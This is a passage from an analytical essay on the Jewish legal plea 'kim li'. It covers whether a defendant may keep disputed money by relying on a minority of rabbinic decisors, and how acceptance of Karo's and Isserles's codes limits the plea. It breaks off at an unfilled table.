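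Jacob Lorberbaum, who wrote the *Netivot ha-Mishpat*, an influential commentary on monetary law, distinguished possession from seizure. If Simeon has had the coins from the start, the judges raise the plea for him. If he seized them, he must raise it himself or the judges take the coins back. The judges plead for orphans in either case. Lorberbaum reasoned that an uncertain claim is enough for a possessor but not for a seizer, who therefore has to say that he took the coins relying on particular decisors.

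Most later authorities don't make this distinction either. It holds only if kim li becomes a certain claim once someone pleads it, and it's hard to see how pleading it could make Simeon any surer about Rashi. Still, Lorberbaum's rule has a practical advantage, because the court doesn't help a person make the argument if he seized property and only later learned that some decisor would have approved.

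### A judge who has made up his mind

Michael Abraham objects to judges using the rules for doubt when they are not in doubt. In *Position Paper of the Eretz Hemdah Legal Institute on Deciding Disputes*, he comments on a proposal for handling disputed law in rabbinical courts. The proposal starts with what judges should do about a doubt. He thinks this is the wrong place to start, because judges who have studied the question and reached a view should rule accordingly. He mentions a well-known story about Eybeschütz and a priest to make the point that someone who knows the truth doesn't have to follow a majority. Earlier authorities say that a judge may not do whatever he wants, which Abraham takes to mean that a judge may not rule by personal preference but may still rule by what he thinks is true.

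The Rosh's wording supports him, because the rule in Sanhedrin 4:6 is for a judge who can't decide. The way courts treat facts supports him too. If reliable witnesses convince the judges that Simeon borrowed the money, the judges don't let him keep it just because another court might have been harder to convince.

The usual reply is that judges are rarely able to decide. De Medina and Colon both said that nobody in their generations could choose between the great authorities, and later rabbis have generally not claimed to be more capable. Machta largely accepts Abraham's principle. He thinks judges who can settle a dispute by their own reasoning probably needn't worry about dissenting opinions, but says they have no tools for deciding between the great medieval authorities. In those cases he would have them treat the opinion that courts ordinarily follow as settled law and make the defendant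 pay on that basis. This would leave the defendant with fewer disputes to rely on.

Abraham calls the judges' humility misplaced. He concedes that many judges are unfit, and that under Isserles's ruling such judges have no authority to decide between opinions. But a judge who believes he is unfit shouldn't serve, and one who accepts the appointment is supposed to be able to form a view.

Much of this disagreement is about what a judge must do to decide between two authorities. If he has to refute Rabbenu Tam, Colon is probably right that nobody can. But a competent judge can often decide if he only has to work through both arguments and find Rashi's more convincing. Maimonides expected later courts to do this when he told people to follow whichever authority argued more convincingly. The Rosh's demand for proof is stricter than a preference for one argument, but he clearly thought some judges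 could meet it.

Abraham weakens his own objection in a different answer, *The Claim of "Kim Li"*. He calls the plea problematic and says it has no clear source, yet he sees room for it even when the judges disagree with the opinion behind it. He writes that the plea belongs to the litigant, who usually isn't a scholar and can reasonably rely on an established decisor and leave the other side to prove its case.

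The two answers are hard to reconcile. If judges must rule according to what they think is true, Simeon's reliance on another decisor shouldn't stop them. If he has a right to rely on a decisor they consider mistaken, that right can't come from Bava Batra 32b as the Rashbam and the Rosh read it. On their reading, Rav Idi left the property alone only because he was in doubt himself.

Someone then asked Abraham whether a defendant could offer his own creative reading of the Talmud instead of citing a decisor. He thought so in principle, if the defendant could persuade the judges that the reading was reasonable, even if they disagreed with it. Judges need to guard against the nonsense a lay defendant may talk, but they don't have that worry when he relies on a leading decisor. Here Abraham is much more permissive than Friedman, who wanted the litigant to bring both a decisor and good arguments.

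Abraham admits that if judges follow their own views, different panels will rule differently on the same facts, so Reuben's chances would depend on who heard his case. He adds that most of the other proposals have the same drawback. Under his approach, judges would at least not have to count decisors, whereas judges who think they can't decide must still work out whether they are in doubt when ten authorities support Reuben and only two support Simeon.

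## Can a minority opinion defeat the majority?

Suppose ten decisors would make Simeon pay the 1,000 coins and two would let him keep them. Many later authorities side with the two, even though the Rosh's rule addressed only a dispute between two great authorities. Machta quotes Ovadia Yosef as saying that two decisors are enough for the possessor to keep the money, even if a hundred would make him pay.

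### Sasson's two proofs

Aaron Sasson made an early case for the minority in responsum 207 of his *Torat Emet*. (Machta calls him Elijah, but Joseph Hacker's *Sasson, Aaron ben Joseph* gives his name as Aaron.) Sasson taught in Salonica and then in Constantinople, where he died in 1626, and his son published the responsa in Venice. According to Hacker, he argued sharply with earlier scholars, including Joseph Colon and Joseph Karo. But on this question he looked to earlier scholars for support.

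Sasson's first proof was the Rosh's responsum about the girl's gift. He asked why the Rosh had cited his teacher, Meir of Rothenburg, for leaving the money with its possessor, when everyone knew that a claimant had to prove his case. Sasson concluded that the Rosh must have meant the less obvious point that the money stays with its possessor even if most authorities rule against the possessor.

Jonathan Eybeschütz rejected this proof in the *Tumim*. The Rosh had elsewhere stated the rule for two authorities who disagree, without mentioning a minority, and Eybeschütz saw the teacher's name only as a restraint on judges. Sasson's inference is also weak because it assumes that the rule for evenly balanced authorities was too obvious to need support. Extending a rule about doubtful facts to disputed law is a real step, and the Rosh had good reason to cite somebody for it.

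Sasson's second proof came from Colon's responsum about the dowry, which says that a litigant can't plead kim li based on a lone opinion. Sasson inferred that a litigant can plead it if a few other decisors share that opinion, even if they are still a minority.

Eybeschütz replied that two or three decisors facing a conspicuous majority also count as "lone". The Shakh had similarly said that even a single decisor is not outvoted by several others unless they are a conspicuous majority. If "lone" is relative, two decisors against three are a genuine split, but two against forty are not. Two against ten could be either, so Colon's words don't settle Simeon's case.

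### The Shakh's argument

The Shakh reached Sasson's conclusion in *Tokfo Kohen*, which he wrote in 1651, but he argued from Shmuel's rule about majorities and not from hints in older responsa. His argument has four steps:

1. A court may take money from its possessor only if the claimant proves his case.
2. The claimant has this burden when the law is in doubt, as well as when the facts are.
3. In a money case, a majority is not proof.
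4. A majority of decisors is a majority like any other.

Ten decisors against two therefore leave Reuben's case unproved, and Simeon keeps the coins.

This argument predates the Shakh. Machta quotes Solomon ha-Kohen, a contemporary on whom Sasson often relied, as writing that a possessor may plead kim li against the majority because the law follows Shmuel. Solomon added that judges shouldn't try to decide which early authorities deserve more reliance.

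Anyone who accepts the Rosh's rule and Shmuel's has already accepted most of this. The doubtful step is comparing a majority of decisors to other majorities. Shmuel was talking about people who buy oxen, and what most buyers want is only indirect evidence of what Reuben wanted, since each bought a different ox for his own reasons. The ten decisors all considered the question on which Simeon's case depends. They are more like ten experts who examined the same ox as two others and disagreed with them.

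The comparison also seems to prove too much, because rabbinical courts themselves decide by majority.

### Two judges against one

If two judges think that Simeon must pay and the third thinks he needn't, Simeon pays. The rule comes from Exodus 23:2, which the rabbis read as a command to follow the many. In Sefaria's partial translation of the Shulchan Aruch, the rule applies even if the third judge is a much greater scholar, provided the other two know his reasoning and still disagree. If a majority could not take money from a possessor, a divided court could never order a defendant to pay.

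The Tosafists gave two answers to this problem. One is in their comments on Bava Kamma 27b, which concerns a man who orders a barrel and gets a jug. Most people use "barrel" and "jug" for different things, but a few mix the words up, so the seller can say that he is one of the few, and the sale stands. The Tosafists asked why the majority does not decide this case when a majority of judges can sentence a man to death. They answered that once judges have voted, the minority among them is treated as if it did not exist. In other monetary cases the minority still counts, and together with the defendant's possession it outweighs the majority.

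Their comments on Sanhedrin 3b give the other answer, that the majority in the ox case is weak. Yeshivat Har Etzion suggests that a majority of judges differs in kind from the majority in the ox case. Three judges are a definite group, and anyone can count the two who agree, whereas "most people buy oxen to plough" is a generalization about human behaviour that isn't based on a count of buyers.

A difficulty with this explanation is that the rabbis of the Talmud also applied Shmuel's rule to strong generalizations, such as the fact that most cows bear live calves. *Majority in Monetary and Capital Cases* (2023), a Hebrew lecture on the tractate Sanhedrin, suggests that this may be why the Tosafists gave a different answer on Bava Kamma.

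Machta links the two answers to the later dispute. If only poor majorities fail, as the Tosafists say on Sanhedrin, then a good majority of decisors is enough to take Simeon's coins from him, and Eybeschütz is right. If all majorities fail in money cases and judges are an exception, as they say on Bava Kamma, then the Shakh is right. This match is attractive but slightly too simple, because even someone who prefers the Bava Kamma answer has to ask why judges are an exception, and the same reason might apply to decisors.

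Machta reports Shimon Shkop's explanation that judges proceed in two steps. They first settle the intellectual question of what the law says about a man in Simeon's position, and who holds the coins is irrelevant to that question. If two of the three judges say that such a man must pay, that is the law. The judges consider taking the coins only after that. Simeon's possession now counts in his favour, but the minority opinion that might have supported it no longer counts. In the ox case, the court still doesn't know what the buyer wanted when it considers the money, so it can combine the possibility that he wanted meat with the seller's possession.

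This seems to favour Reuben, since the ten decisors and the two disagree about the kind of question that Shkop thinks possession can't affect. But a vote settles a question only if the voters have the authority to settle it, as three judges do for the lawsuit in front of them. The ten decisors, who lived in different countries and centuries, never had that authority and were never asked to vote on Simeon's case.

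The judges could get around this by adopting the view of the ten. They would then have voted, perhaps unanimously, and on Shkop's account the minority view would no longer count in that courtroom. The Shakh has to say that they should not vote that way if all they know is that ten outnumber two. So the dispute is about whether judges with no view of their own may adopt the majority's.

Chaim Soloveitchik, a Lithuanian Talmudist who died in 1918, took the Bava Kamma answer more literally. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Mechanics of Achieving a Pesak* explains his view by comparing it to a rule about kosher food. A drop of non-kosher food becomes permitted when it falls into a large enough quantity of kosher food. Similarly, once two judges have outvoted the third, the law treats all three as having given the same opinion. On this view, the majority removes the dissent without making it more likely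 that Simeon owes the money.

The essay finds possible support in a dispute about how to write up a verdict. Reish Lakish wanted the document to list how each judge had ruled, while Rabbi Yochanan wanted it to speak for the court as a whole. In the Jerusalem Talmud's version of Rabbi Yochanan's view, even the dissenting judge has to write that he rules with the others. But the Babylonian rabbis gave more ordinary reasons for the two positions, explaining that Rabbi Yochanan wanted to prevent gossip about the judges and Reish Lakish didn't want the document to look false.

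*Get Pashut*, a later work that also supports the minority plea, similarly argues that a dissenting judge has a special duty to give up his own opinion and sign with the majority, so strictly speaking no majority ever decides anything. Both explanations make it hard to treat decisors as judges, because the two who support Simeon never had to sign with the ten, and their written opinions remain unchanged.

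Eybeschütz had an explanation that would include decisors, and he thought it beyond question. Suppose a hundred buyers sue over goring oxen, and twenty of them had wanted the oxen for meat. A court that always ruled for the buyer would wrongly take money from the twenty sellers who dealt with those meat buyers. A legal question, however, has only one right answer, so if the majority is right, the minority opinion is mistaken and does not truly apply to any defendant. The court has to choose one side as the truth, and the larger side is probably correct.

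Machta thinks this doesn't fit the Tosafists' wording very well. It is also open to the objection that a majority of decisors may be wrong, and a court that follows it will then take money wrongly in every case of that type. If majorities are right about eighty of a hundred disputed laws, a court that always follows the majority will apply twenty wrong rules. It can't tell which defendants it is wronging, but neither could the court in the oxen case. The Shakh would also deny that the court has to choose a side, since it can leave the coins with Simeon without deciding who is right about the law.

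### Authorities who never met

Sasson also argued that decisors should not be counted because they never sat together. If they had, a majority of ten would have heard the arguments of a minority of two, and some might have changed their minds. *Get Pashut* agreed with him. This reasoning fits the rule that two judges may outvote a greater scholar only if they know his reasons, since a decisor in Spain may never have seen the book containing the opposing argument.

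Eybeschütz called this argument strained, because many authors did answer one another in print. Machta's examples include Maimonides's responsa and *Nekudot ha-Kesef*, the Shakh's own attack on a rival commentary.

This is a good answer when the authors lived at the same time and read each other. It is weaker when they lived centuries apart, because the earlier author could not reply to the later one. Even when an attack was published, some authors in the majority may not have read it. In principle, judges could check in each case whether the ten discuss the argument of the two and what they say about it. That takes more work than counting, and judges who did it might well form their own view.

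Meeting also might not have made the majority more trustworthy. Abraham, in *Majority in a Religious Court and in General (Column 79)*, contrasts judges with voters in a democracy. Voters have a right to shape their own future, so their majority counts whether or not it is wise. The case for following a majority of judges is that the larger group is more likely to be right, which Abraham treats as a common-sense judgment about probability rather than a conclusion drawn from a sample of past verdicts.

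The weight of a majority can depend heavily on whether its members reached their opinions independently. Suppose that each decisor independently has a 60 per cent chance of reading the Talmud correctly, and that the two answers are equally likely before any opinions are considered. If ten decisors favour Reuben and two favour Simeon, the chance that Reuben is right is about 96 per cent. But if eight of Reuben's ten merely copied one of the remaining two, each side has only two independent opinions, and the chance drops to 50 per cent.

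Agreement among ten scholars is better evidence if they never met and reached their conclusions separately. A judge should worry more that some of them may have followed a famous teacher without examining the question again. Rabbinic writers regularly rely on their predecessors, so the real figure for a split of ten to two is presumably below 96 per cent, though nobody knows by how much. Sasson was right that a judge can't tell from the count alone how strong the majority is.

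A related argument is that nobody knows who the majority were, because many books have not survived and many scholars never wrote any. Eybeschütz set out this argument on behalf of his opponents before rejecting it. The argument was that nobody can say how many scholars disagreed with Isaac Alfasi, the eleventh-century North African codifier, or with Maimonides in their own day, and that both may have been in the minority.

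This is true, but it doesn't help Simeon much. The lost opinions could just as easily have supported Reuben. Simeon is behind ten to two, so he would have a majority only if at least nine more of the missing scholars sided with him than with Reuben. That may have happened in some disputes, but a judge has no reason to assume it happened in this one.

Eybeschütz had a more general reply to both arguments. If they were sound, he wrote, rabbis could not follow majorities in ritual law either. A decisor who forbade some food might also have changed his mind after hearing the other side, and scholars whose books are lost might also have disagreed about it. Yet rabbis follow the majority of known decisors in ritual questions, even when it is lenient and a mistake would carry the Torah's gravest penalties. He saw no reason to worry about lost books in monetary cases if rabbis don't worry about them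 in ritual ones. He also pointed out that Karo, in the *Beit Yosef*, the long commentary he wrote before the Shulchan Aruch, decided monetary laws by majority despite the possibility that defendants would plead kim li.

The comparison works well against Sasson's argument and the argument from lost books, because neither is specifically about money. It does not work against the Shakh's main argument, because Shmuel himself treated ritual and money differently, so the Shakh can agree with everything Eybeschütz says about food. Refuting the Shakh requires showing that a majority of decisors is not the kind of majority Shmuel had in mind. Eybeschütz tries to show this, but less convincingly than he makes his point about ritual law.

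### If every law is disputed

Eybeschütz also warned that if courts adopted the Shakh's view, a possessor could always find an authority to rely on, because hardly any law in *Choshen Mishpat* is free of dispute in its principle or its details. He feared that "whoever is stronger will prevail" (in Yeshiva.co's translation), and that all the decisors who had gathered proofs and analysed them in depth would have worked for nothing.

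Jacob Hagiz, a rabbi in seventeenth-century Jerusalem, was angrier. He accused a supporter of the plea of undoing the whole of *Choshen Mishpat*, and asked him how long he would go on destroying people's money and helping criminals. He expected that defendants would soon say they held like this or that rabbi of the Mishnah or the Talmud, which would undo the work of the Talmud itself.

The danger that Eybeschütz described grows quickly as a case becomes more complex. Suppose Reuben's claim depends on five separate points of law, and for each point there is an even chance that some minority of decisors supports Simeon. Reuben can collect only if no minority supports Simeon on any of the five. The chance of that is one in 32, or about 3 per cent, even if a large majority supports Reuben on every point. Eybeschütz thought a dispute was much more likely than an even chance.

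The problem would also get worse as rabbis went on writing, with defendants owing less and less. Defendants could cite each new book that favoured them, but a new book that favoured claimants would change nothing under the Shakh's rule, because it would only make a majority larger.

Yossef Carmel adds in the Yeshiva.co article that a court with this reputation would have no cases, since nobody would sue if the defendant could win by finding one or two opinions in his favor. This seems right for claimants who can sue elsewhere, but those who can't, or who feel bound not to, would lose.

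Hagiz probably exaggerated in one respect. The Babylonian Talmud binds everyone, so a defendant has no right to rely on a rabbi whose view it rejected. He can plead kim li in disputes among later authorities because those disputes have not been settled in a comparable way. The Shakh's defenders could add that many lawsuits are about facts, which the decisors' disagreements do not affect. If Simeon denies having borrowed coins but witnesses saw him borrow them, he cannot answer their testimony by citing an unusual opinion about the law of gifts.

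Still, the warning is serious, and the Shakh's argument does not answer it. A rule that a defendant pays only what nearly every scholar says he owes would be definite, but people with good claims could no longer usually collect, and that is one of the main things people want from a law of debts and damages. A careful lender can protect himself against the burden rule in its original form, but not against disagreement among decisors.

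The warning is weak as an argument because it doesn't identify which of the Shakh's steps is wrong. The harm might be a reason to reject Shmuel's rule for disputed law, to let judges decide more questions for themselves, or to give some books enough authority to end the dispute. Eybeschütz favoured the last two. In practice, according to Machta, he let judges decide as they saw fit, and he didn't allow the plea against the rulings of Karo and Isserles.

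The position paper on which Abraham comments reports that most later decisors accepted the Shakh's view with certain limits. Surprisingly, it counts among them Eybeschütz, the plea's best-known critic, on the basis of his own commentary. But if a court allows the plea and then excludes the main codes from it, accepting the Shakh's view may differ little from opposing it in an ordinary lawsuit.

### A reply in 1788, and a conjecture about 1651

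Judah Kahana published *Kuntres ha-Sefekot*, a book on doubtful claims, in 1788, and described it in his introduction as a polemic against *Tokfo Kohen*. One of his targets was the Tosafists' answer on Bava Kamma, which supports the Shakh's position because it treats judges as an exception and gives no force to any other majority.

According to *Majority in Monetary and Capital Cases*, Kahana objected that this answer doesn't resolve the whole difficulty. Courts in capital cases also follow majorities that don't involve judges, such as the usual length of a pregnancy. They also accept that most people can be mistaken about whether a month has had an extra day, so two witnesses whose dates differ by a day don't necessarily contradict each other. No judge is dissenting in these examples, so the answer about outvoted judges can't explain why such generalizations count in capital cases but not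 in the ox case. Kahana also rejected the idea in *Get Pashut* that, because the dissenting judge has to adopt the majority's opinion, no majority really decides a case.

Elchanan Wasserman, a Lithuanian Talmudist of the early twentieth century, defended the Tosafists by pointing out that a defendant in a money case has possession on his side, while a man on trial for his life has nothing comparable. According to the lecture, Aryeh Leib Heller, who wrote the *Ketzot ha-Choshen*, had already considered and rejected this answer. Courts presume that a person is law-abiding until shown otherwise, so the accused man also has something on his side. If a majority can overcome that presumption, it should be able to overcome possession as well.

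The lecture tries to defend the distinction by arguing that the two presumptions differ in kind. A court relies on the presumption about a person's status only when it has no better guide, so any real evidence defeats it. Possession is itself evidence of ownership, and combined with the minority it can equal the evidence of a majority.

This defence of Shmuel's rule would be awkward for the Shakh. Simeon's possession may be evidence that he owns the coins if the doubt is about where he got them. But in his case the parties agree about that, and having the coins is no evidence of how to read a passage of the Talmud. If possession defeats majorities only because it is evidence, it is irrelevant to a purely legal dispute, and the ten decisors should prevail over the two. The Shakh's position is stronger if possession works in the other way, so that a court must leave money where it is until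 it has removed the doubt, however little the possession proves. The case of the dead calf supports him, though Reuben can answer that the judges in that case had no majority that would have settled the matter.

Michal Tikochinsky, in an article on *Kuntres ha-Sefekot*, offers a historical explanation of why the two books are so different. The Shakh became a judge in Vilna at 21 and soon published a commentary that made him famous. He was 27 when the massacres of 1648-49 began in eastern Europe. He wrote *Tokfo Kohen* about two years later, and in 1655 more violence drove him from Vilna. The book is largely about seizure, and Tikochinsky suggests that it reflects a loss of faith in public authority. In her reading, the Shakh was telling people to protect their own property however they could, at a time when governments could not even protect their lives.

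Kahana wrote under Habsburg rule, a few years after Emperor Joseph II issued his edicts of toleration. Many Jews there were hopeful about the state, and Tikochinsky connects this mood with Kahana's desire for institutions to settle disputes. But she also notes that Jewish self-government in Poland had been weakening for decades, and that the neighbouring powers had begun to divide Poland.

Tikochinsky offers this conjecture cautiously. She infers the Shakh's state of mind from the date and subject of his book, and cites no passage in which he connects the law of seizure with the massacres. The massacres could plausibly explain his interest in seizure, but they can't explain where the argument about majorities came from, because Solomon ha-Kohen had already based the plea on Shmuel's rule, and Sasson, who also defended the minority, died 22 years before the massacres began.

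## Which authorities a defendant may rely on

A court that lets Simeon rely on a minority opinion still has to decide which minority opinions count. Ratzon Arusi, an Israeli rabbi whom Radzyner quotes, warns that if a defendant could cite any of them, a court could only mediate, however many decisors supported the claimant. Some courts avoid the problem by telling defendants in advance that they can't use the plea. Other courts need limits, and most of those that rabbis have proposed depend on which books and customs a community already follows.

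### One decisor or two

The simplest limit concerns how many decisors support the defendant. Machta reports general agreement that a defendant can't base the plea on one decisor's opinion if all the others disagree. Two decisors may be enough. Ovadia Yosef allowed a defendant to rely on two against a hundred, citing *Get Pashut* and Benveniste's digest, which reports the same view from several other authorities. The Shakh had also thought a small number sufficient, a position that Yeshiva.co calls shocking.

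Castro may be an exception to the agreement about lone opinions. He compared the plea to relying on Rabbi Eliezer in an emergency. Machta notes in passing that Castro seems to accept a single decisor, since Rabbi Eliezer was one man.

It's hard to see why the second decisor should matter so much. Suppose again that each decisor independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right. A lone decisor facing five others then has about one chance in six of being right, while two facing a hundred have almost no chance. Yet a court that applies this limit may reject the one and accept the two. The second decisor may also be a student who copied the first. The limit is easy to apply and stops a defendant from winning because of one author's mistake, but it doesn't keep out many weak opinions.

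David ibn Abi Zimra, a sixteenth-century rabbi in Egypt, proposed a stricter limit: a defendant can't rely on an early authority against a later one, because the later one had seen the earlier opinion and rejected it. This partly answers Sasson's complaint that the decisors never heard each other's arguments. But it would rule out the plea in many of the disputes for which rabbis developed it. Rabbenu Tam presumably knew what his grandfather Rashi had written, so the man whom Colon allowed to keep what he had seized would have had nothing to rely on.

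### Pleading against the codes

Eybeschütz barred the plea against the rulings of Karo and Isserles. He had a tradition that the scholars of the time had undertaken to follow Karo's Shulchan Aruch and Isserles's glosses in everything. He added that the spirit of God had worked in both men and that providence had guided their words.

The appeal to providence is the weaker of these reasons. Machta finds it hard to understand when a later rabbi repeats it, because rabbis are supposed to decide the law by human reasoning, not divine inspiration. The appeal to acceptance is more promising. The position paper that Abraham discusses starts from the premise that nobody can now settle disputes for all Jews. Even so, a community might still settle them for itself. A rabbi whose rulings a community has accepted as binding is its local authority (*mara de-atra*). The community's consent would give his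 rulings authority there, as the consent of all Israel did for the Babylonian Talmud.

Sephardi courts have long barred defendants from using the plea against Karo's rulings. Machta shows that Yosef, who is often credited with this rule, inherited it from centuries of Sephardi rabbis. Karo himself described a similar practice in his additions to the *Beit Yosef*. After citing the Rosh's demand for proof, he added that judges in his region ordinarily made defendants pay on the authority of Maimonides even though others disagreed. They made an exception for a few rulings that nobody could properly understand. Ibn Abi Zimra reported the same deference to Maimonides in Egypt and Yemen. Sephardi communities later gave Karo's code this status too.

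The bar helps Reuben a good deal, because before lending he can find out what the Shulchan Aruch requires.

Yair Bacharach, a seventeenth-century German rabbi, went furthest, holding that any departure from the ruling of a generally accepted decisor is a plain error, like overlooking a law in the Mishnah. Under the Shulchan Aruch, a court must reverse a judgment that contains such an error. According to the notes to Sefaria's translation, a judge also makes this kind of error if he orders the possessor to hand over the disputed thing when the Talmud leaves the question open, because he has overlooked the rule that the claimant must prove his case. So leaving the coins with Simeon is a plain error if the community's acceptance of Karo has settled the law, but if the law is still unsettled, the court may make a plain error by taking them from him.

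Bacharach qualified his rule by saying that the code binds according to the rulings of later commentators, Falk and above all the Shakh. The Shakh did more than almost anyone to let defendants rely on minority opinions, yet under Bacharach's rule his commentary can settle a dispute and leave Simeon without a plea.

Jacob Reischer doubted that acceptance could justify taking money. A court needs a clear decision before it takes money from a possessor, and he didn't see how a community's habit of following a rabbi could provide one. He also complained that the bar was an innovation by ibn Abi Zimra and Benveniste that no other decisor mentioned. Yosef replied that Karo had already recorded the practice. This answers the complaint about novelty, but it doesn't explain how following a rabbi makes his opinion certain enough to take someone's money. Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz (the Chazon Ish), a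 leading twentieth-century authority, also denied that communities had accepted the rulings of Karo and Isserles as certain.

Karo's opinion may not need to be certain. Two judges can outvote a third without proving him wrong. If a community can give a code the same kind of authority, Reuben meets his burden by pointing to the code, whether or not Karo read the Talmud correctly. Reischer could reply that the Torah gives judges their power, and that a community has no comparable power to take Simeon's money by choosing a book. Bacharach's view depends on the community having that power, and calling a departure from the code an error does not show that the community has it.

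Yosef's own position is unclear. In monetary cases he treated Karo's rulings as settled law, but in a work on the Sabbath he wrote that Sephardim follow Karo only as a rule for acting under doubt. Machta tries to reconcile these positions by suggesting that communities accepted Karo as final in money cases because courts could not otherwise decide anything. This makes sense as policy, but it leaves rabbis more certain of Karo in monetary law than in ritual law, even though under Shmuel's rule about majorities a court needs stronger grounds to move money than a person needs to eat a piece of meat.

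Ashkenazi authorities do not all accept the bar either. Kahana explained it by saying that his communities follow Isserles, but Yitzchak Weiss, a twentieth-century rabbi, noted that several later authorities had allowed the plea even against Isserles's rulings.

### When the code gives two opinions

Even a defendant who must follow Karo may find that Karo recorded an opinion in his favour. Often Karo states a law without naming anyone and then adds that "some say" otherwise. The usual rule is that the law follows the first, anonymous opinion. Benveniste accepted this rule but thought that in monetary matters Karo had included the second opinion so that a possessor could rely on it. Yosef Chayim agreed. He considered it a novelty that courts take money on Karo's authority when other decisors disagree, and did not want to extend this practice to passages where Karo himself gives both views.

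Yosef decided the other way, because the anonymous opinion is Karo's actual ruling. But authorities disagreed about this, so he recommended a compromise (*peshara*), which the court imposes with the parties' prior consent. He wanted it to stay close to the law, so Simeon would presumably pay most of what Reuben claimed.

Elsewhere Karo introduces both opinions with "some say". Several later authorities thought that he meant to rule like the second. Others found passages in the code that did not fit this theory and concluded that he was undecided, in which case the money should stay with Simeon. Yosef Berdugo, a Moroccan rabbi, let the possessor rely on the first opinion unless Karo explicitly said which one he followed, and Yosef cited Berdugo on this. Jacob Abensur, another Moroccan authority, did not allow it. Radzyner mentions a similar disagreement about whether Isserles, when he pairs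 opinions, leaves the question open or rules for the last one.

Karo also wrote responsa and the long *Beit Yosef*, and sometimes his view appears only there. Whether Simeon may oppose it depends on whether the Sephardi communities accepted Karo himself or just his code. Several Sephardi chief rabbis of Jerusalem, who held the title Rishon le-Zion, disagreed about this in the early nineteenth century. Moses Joseph Mayuchas, chief rabbi in 1802, said that only the Shulchan Aruch was binding and that a defendant could plead kim li against Karo's responsa as he could against any recent author. Solomon Moses Suzin, who became chief rabbi in 1824, also set the Shulchan Aruch apart, because two hundred rabbis had endorsed it. Yosef agreed with him. But Joseph Hazan, appointed in 1818, thought that Sephardim had accepted Karo himself, so everything he wrote was binding, and his responsa didn't need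 to be accepted separately.

Hayyim Joseph David Azulai, an eighteenth-century scholar from Jerusalem, in one place preferred Karo's responsa to his code, because Karo wrote the responsa to decide actual cases. But at the end of the same book, Azulai suggested that people had accepted only the code. Machta thinks it more likely that they accepted Karo's rulings in general, including the responsa.

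The same question arises for opinions that Karo never saw. Many medieval works, and better manuscripts of known ones, have come to light since the sixteenth century, and some contain opinions that would help a defendant. Isserles, following Colon, ruled that a court can sometimes set aside a later decision on the ground that its author would have changed his mind had he known the earlier text. Hazan applied this reasoning even to established customs. Ben Zion Abba Shaul, a twentieth-century Jerusalem rabbi, held that Karo's rulings stand exactly as he wrote them, but Yosef was sure that Karo, who took no pride in his own decisions, would have changed his mind.

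Machta objects that nobody can know this, because Karo might have read the new text and disagreed with it, as he sometimes did with his sources in the *Beit Yosef*. Yosef's answer is also hard to reconcile with his view that communities accepted the book, because if they did, it shouldn't matter what its author would have thought later. Abba Shaul is more consistent here, though his approach means that Simeon can lose because of a ruling based on a faulty manuscript.

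### A divorced mother and the custom of the courts

A court may also have an established practice on a disputed point. Yosef encountered one in 1957 or 1958 as a judge in Petah Tikva. In her divorce, a woman had undertaken before a court to pay half the cost of maintaining her children. Her former husband later asked for more because prices had risen, and she replied that she didn't owe even the original amount.

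Part of the dispute was whether someone can bind himself to make a gift of no fixed amount, since the mother had promised a share of a cost that could change. Maimonides, following his teachers, held that such a promise isn't binding. Rabad and most medieval authorities thought it was, and Karo ruled with them in the Shulchan Aruch. Maimonides and Rabad also disagreed about a guarantor who doesn't specify the amount. Sefaria's *Migdal Oz on Mishneh Torah, Creditor and Debtor.25.13*, a commentary on Maimonides's code, connects that disagreement to an older one about a man who agrees to support his wife's children.

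So Maimonides supported the mother, but the majority, the Shulchan Aruch and the courts' practice were against her. Ben-Zion Uziel and Isaac Herzog, the Sephardi and Ashkenazi chief rabbis, had written that rabbinical courts in the Land of Israel customarily ruled against Maimonides on this point. They concluded that judges should not follow him even to let a woman keep money she already had.

Yosef exempted her from the payments. He reasoned that Maimonides, too, was an accepted authority in the Land of Israel, so a defendant there could rely on him even where Karo had ruled otherwise in his code. Karo offers some support for this. He wrote in a responsum that where a community had accepted Maimonides, a court shouldn't take money against Maimonides's opinion even if many others disagreed, and that the possessor could also plead kim li.

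Yosef noted that later authorities disagreed about whether custom could defeat the plea. Solomon ha-Kohen had allowed the plea even if courts did the opposite every day. Yom Tov Algazi, an eighteenth-century Jerusalem rabbi, and *Get Pashut* had allowed it even in places that followed Karo. Given this disagreement, Yosef thought no judge should dare to take the money from the mother.

This last step is risky because Yosef resolves a dispute about the limits of the plea in the possessor's favour. If judges always did that, almost no limit would survive. Simeon could answer the bar on pleading against Karo by saying that he holds as Reischer does, and the bar on lone opinions by citing Castro. Yosef didn't go that far, since he enforced the bar on pleading against Karo despite Reischer's objection. But that means some disputes about the plea are settled enough for a court to act on, so he needed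 to explain why the dispute over the practice that Uziel and Herzog had described wasn't one of them.

Letting a defendant choose between two local authorities has a similar effect. If Karo and Maimonides disagree, the mother can rely on whichever exempts her, while her former husband needs both to support his claim. Yosef later softened his position, writing that a judge who orders payment by following Karo against Maimonides has a basis for doing so.

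The parents' expectations also matter. The mother had made her promise in a rabbinical court, and by the chief rabbis' account those courts enforced such promises. Her former husband may well have agreed to the divorce terms on that assumption, and once she was exempt he presumably had to cover her half. A practice that both sides could have known about seems a better basis for the decision than an opinion the courts had stopped applying. But she may not have known that her share could grow with prices, and Maimonides' concern was uncertainty about the amount.

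Rabbis in Salonica had argued about custom in more general terms. Yitzhak Hasid held that authorities disagreed only about whether a defendant could plead "kim li" against the direction of the Talmudic discussions. He thought they would all reject the plea if a fixed custom had decided the question. According to Machta, a custom settles the law completely, whereas an opinion that goes against the direction of a Talmudic discussion remains valid, even if judges shouldn't normally follow it.

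David Carasso, also of Salonica, thought this distinction made no sense. He pointed out that Maimonides understood the Talmud's phrase about the direction of the discussion to mean the prevailing practice. The Shulchan Aruch has the same idea in its rules on judicial mistakes, where, according to the summary on dafyomi.co.il, a judge errs in his judgment if he picks one side of an unsettled Talmudic dispute without knowing that everyone follows the other. If the direction of the discussion and the prevailing practice are the same thing, Hasid can't allow the plea against one and forbid it against the other.

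That argument weakens Hasid's distinction, but it doesn't show that a defendant may plead against custom. One could equally conclude, as several authorities did, that he may plead against neither. Jacob Alfandari, who wrote in Turkey about three hundred years ago, said he had found nothing written on the question.

### A Sephardi sued by an Ashkenazi

Acceptance works only if everyone in the courtroom has accepted the same authority. Suppose Simeon is Sephardi, Reuben is Ashkenazi, and Karo and Isserles disagree about the 1,000 coins. If Karo would make Simeon pay and Isserles wouldn't, Simeon might tell Reuben, "I hold as your own rabbi does." Alternatively, Isserles might require payment when Karo doesn't.

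Judges could follow the defendant's custom, their own court's custom, or the principle that doing nothing is safer. The table gives the result in each case.

| What the judges follow | Karo: pay. Isserles: keep | Karo: keep. Isserles: pay |
|---|---|---|
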